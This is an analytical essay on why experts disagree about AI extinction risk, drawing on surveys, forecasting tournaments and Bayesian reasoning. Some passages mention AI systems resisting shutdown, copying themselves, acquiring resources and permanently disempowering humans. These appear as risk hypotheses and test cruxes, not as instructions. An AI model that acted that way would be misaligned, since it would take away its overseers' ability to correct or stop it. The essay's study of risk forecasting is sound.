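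Intelligence analysts are another useful comparison because their job is to assess threats. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study by Valerie Reyna and colleagues in which analysts were more likely than college students to show a framing effect on the disease problem. They also cite a review of many framing experiments that found no significant difference between types of participant.

### What carries over to AI risk

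We can't infer from these experiments how far wording or order would move an AI researcher's estimate. In the disease problem, people know all the probabilities and choose between two programmes. A 47-point difference in how many choose the gamble doesn't imply that anyone's estimate of extinction risk would change by 47 points, or at all.

The experiments cast doubt on the idea that intelligence, training and familiarity with the subject make experts immune. They also suggest that adding a line to a survey asking people to think carefully would do little good. However, the reflection in the 2015 study lasted a minute or two. Someone who has spent a year building a model of AI progress has reflected in a very different sense, and may be much harder to sway with a change of wording.

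Feedback is probably a more important difference between professions. Critics of the expertise defence argue that philosophers don't get the kind of feedback that would teach them to avoid distorted intuitions. A chess player quickly finds out that a move was bad, and a doctor often learns whether a diagnosis was right, but philosophers never find out the correct answer to the trolley problem. AI researchers get plenty of feedback on whether their code runs and their models improve, but none on whether a 5% estimate of extinction was too high. In this respect, they resemble philosophers more than doctors, let alone trained forecasters, who practise on questions with known outcomes.

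Grace and colleagues describe the respondents to the AI Impacts surveys as experts in AI rather than in forecasting. They think quantitative training might make such people less prone than college graduates to shift their estimates enormously after seeing examples of rare events. That is plausible, but the training evidently didn't make the respondents immune to framing when they forecast high-level machine intelligence.

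Rini's point about familiarity is less reassuring when applied to AI researchers. If people resist framing by repeating an answer they settled on long ago, familiarity protects only those who already have an answer. Few respondents to the 2023 survey had thought much about timing, and only 10.3% said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI.

### Knowledge and concern among AI researchers

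In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, neither seniority nor citation counts predicted when an AI researcher expected HLMI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. We would not expect this if high estimates came mainly from inexperience with small probabilities, as the college graduates' answers might suggest.

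But these results show how high the estimates are, not how much they change with the wording. Researchers who have thought a lot about AI risk might average 20% whatever the wording, or 15% with one wording and 25% with another. The survey team has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could check whether the 17-year gap between the two formats is smaller among people who had thought a great deal about timing. If they made up 7.6% of those who forecast HLMI, as they did of respondents overall, there would be about 130 of them, or 65 for each format, which is enough to detect only a very large difference.

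In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked more directly at what AI experts know about the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 responded. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

Many respondents were unfamiliar with the safety ideas. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. (The abstract says only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) The figure for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than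 people, was 58%. Even so, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

People who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in answers.

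Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises. Many AI researchers, by contrast, think it is the concern that comes from misunderstanding. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of those asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. Neither Field's correlations nor this opinion poll shows who is right.

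Learning about instrumental convergence might make people worry about AI. But people who already worry are more likely to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary. Sceptics have less reason to study a field they think addresses an imaginary problem. The same two explanations fit the AI Impacts result, since thinking about AI risk may raise people's estimates, or high estimates may give them a reason to think about it.

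The mix of people in the sample could also produce a correlation. Field sent the survey to AI safety researchers from a fellowship programme, and safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample. In a hypothetical sample of 100 people, ten are safety researchers, who all know about scalable oversight, and none of them believes that we can always turn AI off. Of the other 90, 15 know about scalable oversight, and 40% of both the 15 who know about it and the 75 who don't think we can always turn AI off.

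| | Number of people | Believe we can always turn AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar with scalable oversight | 25 | 6 (24%) |
| Unfamiliar | 75 | 30 (40%) |

In this example, familiarity makes no difference among the 90, yet the whole sample shows a 16-point gap. The real gap was 26 points, so a handful of safety researchers could account for much of it, though perhaps not all. A simple check would be to leave out the safety researchers and compare the remaining academics and engineers with one another.

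Field's survey also included a small experiment that could have shown whether arguments change experts' minds. Each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Agreement with the nine statements changed little, and the passages' effects did not differ significantly.

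Field takes this as a sign that experts have robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some may also have known the arguments already and so had no reason to change their minds. Reading a short passage is also a poor substitute for knowing a field.

A better experiment would recruit several hundred AI researchers who know little about AI safety and give a random half of them a short course on it, covering the main objections as well as the arguments. The other half would take an equally long course on something else. If the two groups then differed in how worried they were, the safety course would be the likely cause. The organisers could also ask for HLMI forecasts afterwards, asking half of each group how probable HLMI is by certain years and the other half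 in what year it will reach certain probabilities. If the gap between the two formats were smaller among those who took the safety course, that would be evidence that knowledge makes researchers less susceptible to framing, whichever way it moves their estimates.

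## Do experts change their minds when they argue with people who disagree?

The AI experts in Field's survey each read one short passage and did not debate anyone. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 participants, divided almost equally between domain experts and superforecasters, had four months to argue with well-informed opponents and a financial incentive to be persuasive. By the end, the typical AI expert still thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the typical superforecaster did.

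### How the tournament worked

A recruitment notice in *Open Thread 222*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000 for about three hours a week over a few months. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which were experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons or climate change. In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger calls the experts a convenience sample because it included only those who wanted to spend months forecasting.

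The tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the launch of ChatGPT. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised their forecasts in teams, with superforecasters in some and experts from all the fields in others. Next, the organisers combined these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and wrote more than five million words.

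The organisers rewarded persuasion by letting teammates vote on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and paying the winners. They also set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. But the promise of a small bonus in 2100 would motivate few people to try harder on long-range forecasts today.

For the long-range questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. In a simple version, the penalty is

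(*q* − *m*)²

where *q* is a participant's prediction of what a chosen group will say and *m* is the group's median answer. A participant who believes that the risk is 10%, but expects the superforecasters' median to be 1%, should answer 1%.

Scoring people on how well they predict a group's answers can encourage accuracy if the group is good at forecasting. Someone with no reason to think the group is wrong can best predict its answer by working out the right one. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method with about 1,500 members of the public on questions whose outcomes could be checked. Participants scored against superforecasters' answers were as accurate as those scored against the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a third group with neither incentive.

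The method is less convincing when people think the chosen group is mistaken, as many AI experts presumably thought the superforecasters were, because it then rewards them for predicting the mistake. The organisers therefore also asked participants for their own beliefs, without rewarding accuracy, and the tournament's main results come from those answers.

### What four months of argument changed

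| Median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | First private forecast | End of tournament |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Difference | 5.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters halved in percentage points, nearly all of it because the experts lowered their estimates. The superforecasters' median fell slightly, when it should have risen if the two sides had persuaded each other.

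Karger hesitates to attribute even the experts' change to the debate. The convergence is statistically significant (*p* < .05) only if we treat the forecasts as independent, but teammates had been reading each other's arguments for months. News about growing interest in AI safety might also have reassured the experts. On most questions, he saw little convergence. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

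Many people also left before the end. A commenter on the institute's announcement gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Dropout can move a median without anyone changing their mind. Suppose five experts put the risk at 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%. The median is 6%, but if the two most worried experts leave, it falls to 3%. Nobody has shown that this happened in the tournament, and Karger suspects that those who left would not have changed their forecasts much. But he considers dropout a big problem for measuring how far the debate changed people's minds.

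Participants explained the lack of persuasion in different ways. Damien Laird had often changed views in conversation, but could not recall written comments, with long gaps between replies, working as well. Another participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics, then forgetting the details while waiting more than a week for feedback. This person knew most teammates only by anonymous usernames, and their notes seemed hastily written. A third suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

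Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, thought some were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

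### A longer argument between fewer people

In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). It recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI, whom it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants.

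The project defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people lived comfortably under the permanent control of AI would not count, so the estimates are not directly comparable with answers to the AI Impacts question, which included permanent disempowerment.

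Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading on the case for AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and most calls had a moderator. Each person had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for evidence that might change their minds.

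At the end, participants named the three best arguments on each side. The researchers found that the arguments each group gave for its own side largely matched those its opponents gave for it. For example, both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone as an argument for lower risk. One concerned participant summarised the sceptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would all have to go wrong. As an argument for the concerned side, the same participant wrote "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would all have to go right.

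This is good evidence that participants knew the other side's main arguments, though it may not show that they understood those arguments deeply. Some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. In a stricter test, judges would read the summaries without knowing who wrote them and try to tell sceptics from concerned participants imitating sceptics.

Even so, the estimates barely converged.

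| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

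The study had 22 participants, chosen because they strongly disagreed, so we can't infer from it how often AI experts in general change their minds. But it does make lack of effort a much less plausible explanation for the tournament's results. Karger accepts that critics can always ask for more hours, but sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

### What the two sides disagreed about

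Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement with the other side's arguments, different expectations for the years up to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and different general views of how the world works. They found moderate evidence against the first explanation.

If the groups had mainly disagreed about the next few years, events would soon show who was right. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible tests, which they called cruxes, and selected 33 for quick forecasts. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was by 2030 and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened.

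One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

The sceptics' answers help to explain why the reduction was so small. According to Karger, they saw about a 1% chance of such a finding, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. Write *x* for their estimate if there is no such finding. To be consistent, their current estimate must equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities:

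0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x*

This makes *x* about 0.09%. The sceptics would become ten times as worried if the finding came, but they were 99% sure it would not, and its absence would hardly change their minds. Concerned participants could change their minds more, because they would worry less if AI kept improving for years without showing these abilities.

Several surprises together might change people's minds much more than one alone. But the researchers asked about each crux separately, because 30 yes-or-no questions have over a billion possible combinations of answers. People may also be wrong about how they will react to events.

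The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also gave similar probabilities that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes in the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

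Timing therefore explains part of the disagreement, but it is hard to say how much, because the thousand-year question both covered a longer period and added outcomes less severe than extinction, such as the loss of half the population or very low wellbeing. Adding milder outcomes does not close the gap on its own. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the median was 1% among the sceptics and 32% in the concerned group.

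The researchers also found evidence that the two groups had different general outlooks on the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

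### Were they looking for confirmation?

In their published article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues propose a psychological explanation for the lack of persuasion. They argue that the lack of persuasion would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically by Bayes's rule, but less so if people with limited time and attention looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they had little risk of being embarrassed by later events.

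The article gives two findings in support. The people most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, which could soon be proved wrong. They also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

The difference between short-range and long-range forecasts fits the theory, but it can also be explained without assuming that people are less careful at long range. Karger told Rodriguez that a flat line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart near the start. Suppose two people agree that some measure of AI ability stands at 10. One expects it to rise by 1 point a year, and the other expects it to grow by 10% a year. After two years, their forecasts are 12 and 12.1. After 78 years, the time from the tournament to 2100, they are 88 and about 17,000.

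The overestimates are stronger evidence of error because the organisers could compare them with what other participants said. But people can misjudge others' opinions without looking for confirmation of their own. If most of your colleagues worry about AI, you may reasonably expect strangers to worry too, and so misjudge a tournament in which half the participants are superforecasters. To distinguish this from a biased search, researchers could ask participants how worried their colleagues are, then check whether, among people with similarly worried colleagues, those who are more worried themselves still overestimate others' forecasts by more.

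The label "confirmation bias" covers several processes. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by an alignment researcher who used to study bias in intelligence analysis, attributes confirmation bias mainly to motivated reasoning, differing prior beliefs, the discounting of evidence, and a preference for beliefs that fit together. The essay describes several of these as partly rational. Someone may be right to discount a surprising result because it contradicts a lot of earlier evidence.

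### How far apart can rational people stay?

Bayes's rule allows people to disagree for a long time if they start far apart. Take a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned person at 25%, the medians at the start of the adversarial collaboration. Both learn of a finding that they agree is three times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as it is if AI is not. Each multiplies their odds by three:

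Sceptic: 1:999 becomes 3:999, or about 0.3%

Concerned person: 1:3 becomes 3:3, or 50%

They have responded to the evidence in the same way, yet the gap between them has doubled. The table shows what would happen with more findings of the same strength, or with a finding that is three times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. It assumes the findings are independent.

| What both people learn | Sceptic | Concerned person | Gap in percentage points |
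|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| One finding that suggests danger | 0.3% | 50% | 49.7 |
| Seven findings that suggest danger | 69% | 99.9% | 31 |
| One finding that suggests safety | 0.03% | 10% | 10 |

The sceptic needs seven such findings to think catastrophe more likely than not, compared with two for the concerned person. A few months of debate are unlikely to supply seven strong, independent findings. Many arguments about AI risk overlap, and participants who already knew them had little reason to revise their estimates again. So the failure to converge doesn't show that either side was biased.

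The calculation does not prove that the participants were rational either, because it takes the 0.1% and the 25% as given, and bias may have produced one or both. It also leaves out what people could learn from the disagreement itself. If a careful person has spent 80 hours on the same evidence and reached an estimate 250 times lower than yours, that is some reason to doubt your own. You might be justified in ignoring their estimate if you can identify their mistake, but participants on both sides presumably thought they could.

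People may also disagree about how strong a piece of evidence is. If a model resists being switched off in a laboratory test, a concerned researcher may think that result is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. A sceptic may think it is only slightly more likely, because the test was artificial. There may be no obvious correct figure, and both can follow Bayes's rule and still reach different conclusions. This makes bias harder to recognise from their final estimates alone.

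### Telling bias from different starting points

The direction in which people change their minds can help show whether they are weighing evidence or looking for confirmation. People who follow Bayes's rule may change their minds a great deal, but they can't expect beforehand to move in a particular direction, because if they did, they should already have moved. People who mainly look for confirmation should tend to become more extreme in the view they started with, whether that was worry or scepticism.

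This did not happen in either project. In the tournament, the AI experts' median fell. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median fell and the sceptics' rose slightly. These results are evidence against the idea that participants were strongly seeking confirmation of their views during the debates. They are weaker evidence about the years beforehand, when participants formed their opinions without an opponent checking their reasoning.

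A more direct test would vary whether experts expect feedback, since Karger and colleagues theorise that people search more selectively when they don't expect events to prove them wrong. Researchers could give AI experts questions about the next two years and tell a random half that they will publish their accuracy scores with their names. The other half would expect no scoring. If that half's forecasts were further towards their own side, fear of embarrassment would probably explain the difference, because random assignment would rule out different starting assumptions.

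The adversarial collaboration allows another test in 2030. In 2023, its participants recorded how worried they would be if particular events happened by 2030, and researchers can compare those answers with the participants' new estimates. A sceptic who predicted moving to 1% after the METR finding, but stays at 0.1% when it arrives, might have learned something reassuring in the meantime. But if people on both sides tend to update as they predicted only when events support their view, different starting assumptions won't explain the pattern, because each person's prediction already took those assumptions into account.

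## Are high estimates or low estimates more likely to be products of bias?

In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' initial median estimate was 0.1% and the concerned participants' was 25%. General psychology offers plausible reasons to suspect bias in both. But researchers have tested few of these reasons on people judging AI risk, and the tests so far don't show whether the errors make estimates too high or too low overall.

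### Vivid stories

Killer robots are easy to picture because they have appeared in novels and films for a century. This could inflate estimates of AI risk, since people judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. In research that Yudkowsky cites, people greatly overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, but disease killed about 16 times as many. Their errors correlated strongly with what two newspapers reported (.85 and .89).

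No comparable study seems to exist for AI risk, so the effect of fiction on experts' estimates is only an inference. Fiction could even lower their estimates, because a researcher who associates AI takeover with *The Terminator* may find the idea too silly to consider.

Detailed scenarios can lead people into the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 study, professional analysts rated a break in US–Soviet relations as more probable when it came with a Russian invasion of Poland. The invasion makes the story more convincing because it supplies a reason for the break, which is hard to imagine on its own.

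Careless reading doesn't explain such errors. In another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 125 students bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. Each student chose one of three sequences and would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls. Most students (65%) chose green-red-green-red-red-red, even though another option was the same sequence without the first green. The longer sequence cannot appear unless the shorter one does, but it looks more typical of a mostly green die.

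When people rate a detailed scenario as more likely than the broader event that includes it, they may be underestimating the broader event rather than overestimating the scenario. Suppose, using invented numbers for the analysts' task, that an invasion of Poland has a 2% chance of happening and would then have a 50% chance of ending relations, and that the chance of relations ending without an invasion is 0.5%. The probability of both the invasion and the break is then 1%, and the probability of a break for any reason is 1.5%. Analysts who read about the invasion might correctly answer 1%, while those asked only about the break might not think of Poland and answer 0.5%. Only the second group's estimate would be wrong, and it would be too low.

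The closest thing to a measurement of this fallacy in AI experts has the same ambiguity. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a higher average probability to extinction through loss of control than to extinction through AI advances in general. Naming loss of control may have inflated their answers, or they may have thought of too few dangers when answering the general question.

Detailed stories can also reassure people and lower their estimates of risk. Yudkowsky notes that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all go right and underestimate the chance that at least one will go wrong. If humanity's safety depended on seven independent safeguards, each with a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all seven holding would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Someone who hears a confident account of each safeguard might put it much higher. Blaming the conjunction fallacy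 for an estimate therefore requires knowing whether the person was picturing a detailed route to disaster or to safety.

### Repeated warnings

People also tend to believe claims they have heard many times, even claims that contradict what they already know. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and people underestimate how much it influences them. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that repeated alarming headlines could make people more worried about AI and repeated company assurances could make them less worried, but they do not measure either effect.

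Repetition within a community can also mislead outsiders, because a shared opinion looks like several separate ones. Suppose five experts warn of a catastrophe, and a listener thinks each independent warning should double the odds. If the listener starts at 10%, or odds of 1:9, five independent warnings would raise the odds to 32:9, or 78%. But if all five experts took their view from the same book, their warnings should count as one and raise the odds only to 2:9, or 18%. The same correction applies to five optimists who share a source.

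### Who answers the surveys

Critics of the 2023 AI Impacts survey have complained that worried researchers may have been more willing to answer it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them adopted an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism.

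Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. She answered the charge of belonging to the movement by saying that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs were "more all over the place than people think".

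The survey's results weaken two of the objections. The question that told people to assume machine intelligence produced a lower average for the worst outcome than the extinction questions did. The average rose when a question named loss of control as the mechanism, so more specific questions of the kind van Erven wanted might have produced more alarming answers.

Dietterich's refusal is a bigger problem, because every sceptic who refuses leaves a larger share of worried people in the sample. According to Grace and colleagues, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing, while 2,778 answered at least some of it. Of those who answered the general question about extinction, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%. If all 492 would have answered below 10%, the figure for everyone who opened the survey would be about 40%. Many were probably just busy, so the correction is likely to be smaller.

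Far more people never opened the survey. The response rate was 15%, so the share of all contacted researchers who would answer at least 10% could be anywhere from 7%, if no non-respondent would, to 92%, if all of them would. Neither extreme is credible, but there could plausibly be a moderate bias. The true share would be 30% if worried researchers were about twice as likely to respond as the rest (roughly 24% versus 11%).

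The organisers tried to prevent this. They offered $50 for taking part and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", although the invitation linked to earlier surveys, from which recipients could work out what the survey would ask about. They also compared public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. This supports a guess by Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who told Scientific American that junior people would be keener to answer.

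These imbalances probably had little effect on the results, because the characteristics hardly predicted people's answers. The median estimate for extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. But the organisers could not look up non-respondents' views on extinction, so their check could not detect whether those views affected who responded.

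Grace and colleagues also argue that committed worriers cannot have dominated the sample, because only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. That figure leaves out people who answered "a lot", some of whom may also have been committed worriers. Comparing the groups gives a better argument. People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9% for extinction, while people who had thought little gave 5%, the same as the survey's overall median on the general question. Having too many respondents with a strong interest in the subject may have raised the average, but it can't explain the 5% median among people who had thought little about it.

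Results from other teams' surveys are mixed. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers about the same five outcomes of machine intelligence as the AI Impacts surveys. The median probability given to the worst outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of the target population took part, so self-selection could have affected the result even more.

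Self-selection is easier to see in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. The median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 4.75% among specialists in existential risk generally, 3% among AI experts, and 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks. Even the 2% estimate was about five times the superforecasters' median. The meetups may have influenced some of the experts, but people who already worry about AI also have a reason to go to them.

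### Reasons to distrust low estimates

The main argument that bias lowers estimates is Yudkowsky's point that nobody remembers a human extinction. In support, he cites research on dams and levees, which make floods rarer and so lead people to take fewer precautions. When a flood does come, it causes so much more damage that average yearly damage rises. He also describes a trader whose strategy went six years without a bad quarter, made nearly $80 million, and then lost $300 million in one catastrophe.

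AI developers could make the same mistake if years of small, fixable failures convinced them that every failure would be fixable. This too is an inference, since nobody seems to have measured it in people judging AI risk. A good safety record is evidence, so a forecaster who lowers an estimate because of one isn't necessarily biased. But today's record comes from systems much weaker than the ones people fear.

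Insensitivity to scale is a less convincing reason to think that estimates are too low. When people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds as 200,000, their offers reflected how much they cared, not how likely they thought the birds were to die. Similarly, an AI researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5% and give it no more thought than a 5% chance of losing a grant. The researcher's priorities would be seriously wrong, but the 5% estimate might still be right.

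People may also project accelerating growth in a straight line, and so expect dangerous AI too late. The 2023 AI Impacts survey contains some indirect evidence. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues assumed each area would continue at the same pace, so an area that had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another 15. On that assumption, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. It should get there sooner if progress is accelerating, and 60% of respondents said their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it, while 17% said the first half was faster.

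Yet the combined forecast put high-level machine intelligence 24 years away, later than even the straight line implied, so most respondents probably weren't simply projecting rapid growth into the future. This doesn't prove that they underestimated acceleration, because machines must master the slowest areas as well as the median one before they can do every task. Testing directly whether they expected progress too late requires forecasts whose dates have already passed.

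Finally, people who make money from AI may not want to believe that it is dangerous. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) analysed what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about the risks and effects of AI. Guests from industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions. This comparison covers every kind of AI risk, from job losses to extinction. Money is only one possible explanation for the difference, because people who fear AI may avoid working for AI companies, and employees may choose their words carefully in public. In the AI Impacts survey, where answers were anonymous, the median estimate of extinction risk was the same for industry and academic researchers.

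Financial interest could also raise estimates. A charity that works on AI safety may raise more money if donors are frightened, and a company may benefit if investors think its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. Nobody has measured how strongly any of these incentives affects experts' estimates.

### What optimists and pessimists argue about

Substantive disagreements between optimists and pessimists about existential risk might suggest that bias isn't the only reason their views differ. Truong and colleagues looked for such disagreements in a study that first appeared in December 2025 and whose September 2026 revision covers 493 podcast episodes. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for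 root disagreements, meaning those that didn't depend on an earlier disagreement. The researchers found at least one disagreement between premises in 7,477 pairs.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |
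| Definition | 4.0% | 5.5% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over causal claims and forecasts. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, expects machines to become more intelligent gradually, so engineers can add safeguards along the way and use good AI systems against bad ones. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, argues that no one can guarantee permanent control over systems that modify themselves, and that humanity would get no second chance. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how the technology will develop and whether people could recover from a failure.

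The boundaries between the categories are blurry. In the December 2025 version, the models found a single root disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy, over whether people can control advanced AI at all, and classified it as factual. In the revision, they found three and classified them as a forecast, a causal claim and a fact. Two human reviewers checked whether the models had reported 200 of the extracted arguments correctly and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not test how well the models had classified the disagreements.

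The study also can't rule out bias, because the reasons people give for a belief may not be what caused it. An executive whose financial interests lead them to believe AI is safe will probably defend that belief with causal claims about safeguards.

Guests seldom gave psychological explanations for their opponents' views. In six of the 106 pessimistic arguments about existential risk, they cited complacency or denial, including the idea that researchers avoid the subject because it is unsettling. In the 87 optimistic arguments, they attributed fear of AI twice to fiction and culture and once to prominent men's anxiety about losing their status as the cleverest people around, and they once compared it to religious belief. These counts come from a catalogue of causal arguments, so they may leave out passing insults.

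The two sides used psychology for different purposes. The pessimists see complacency as part of the danger, because people who don't take a risk seriously will do less to prevent it. The optimists who mentioned fiction or status were explaining why, in their view, other people overestimate the danger.

### When a belief has a suspect origin

Even if some scientists fear AI because it threatens their status, AI might still be dangerous. Someone who fears a neighbour's dog only because a different dog once bit him has a poor reason for his fear, but the neighbour's dog may bite too. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy.

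Still, a suspect origin can be a good reason to give less weight to someone's word. Suppose a careful expert has an 80% chance of warning of a catastrophe if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not. The warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so it multiplies a listener's odds that the danger is real by four. A second expert warns half the time regardless of the evidence and otherwise judges as carefully as the first. This expert has a 90% chance of warning if the danger is real and a 60% chance if it is not, so the warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A listener who starts at 10% should move to about 31% after the first expert's warning, but only to about 14% after the second's.

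| Expert | Listener's estimate after a warning | Listener's estimate after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 31% | 3% |
| Warns automatically half the time | 14% | 3% |
| Always warns | 10% | Never happens |

A listener who learns that an expert always warns of danger should return to their original estimate of 10%, but go no lower, because a warning the expert would have given anyway is not evidence of either danger or safety. If an expert often warns automatically, a reassurance from that expert is still as strong as evidence as it would be without the bias, because the bias could not have produced it.

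By the same reasoning, a warning from someone with an interest in reassuring people deserves full weight. This might apply to Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk of extinction above 10% and works for a company that sells AI. But listeners would have to be confident that he has an interest in reassuring people, and critics who think that talk of danger helps to sell AI would dispute that.

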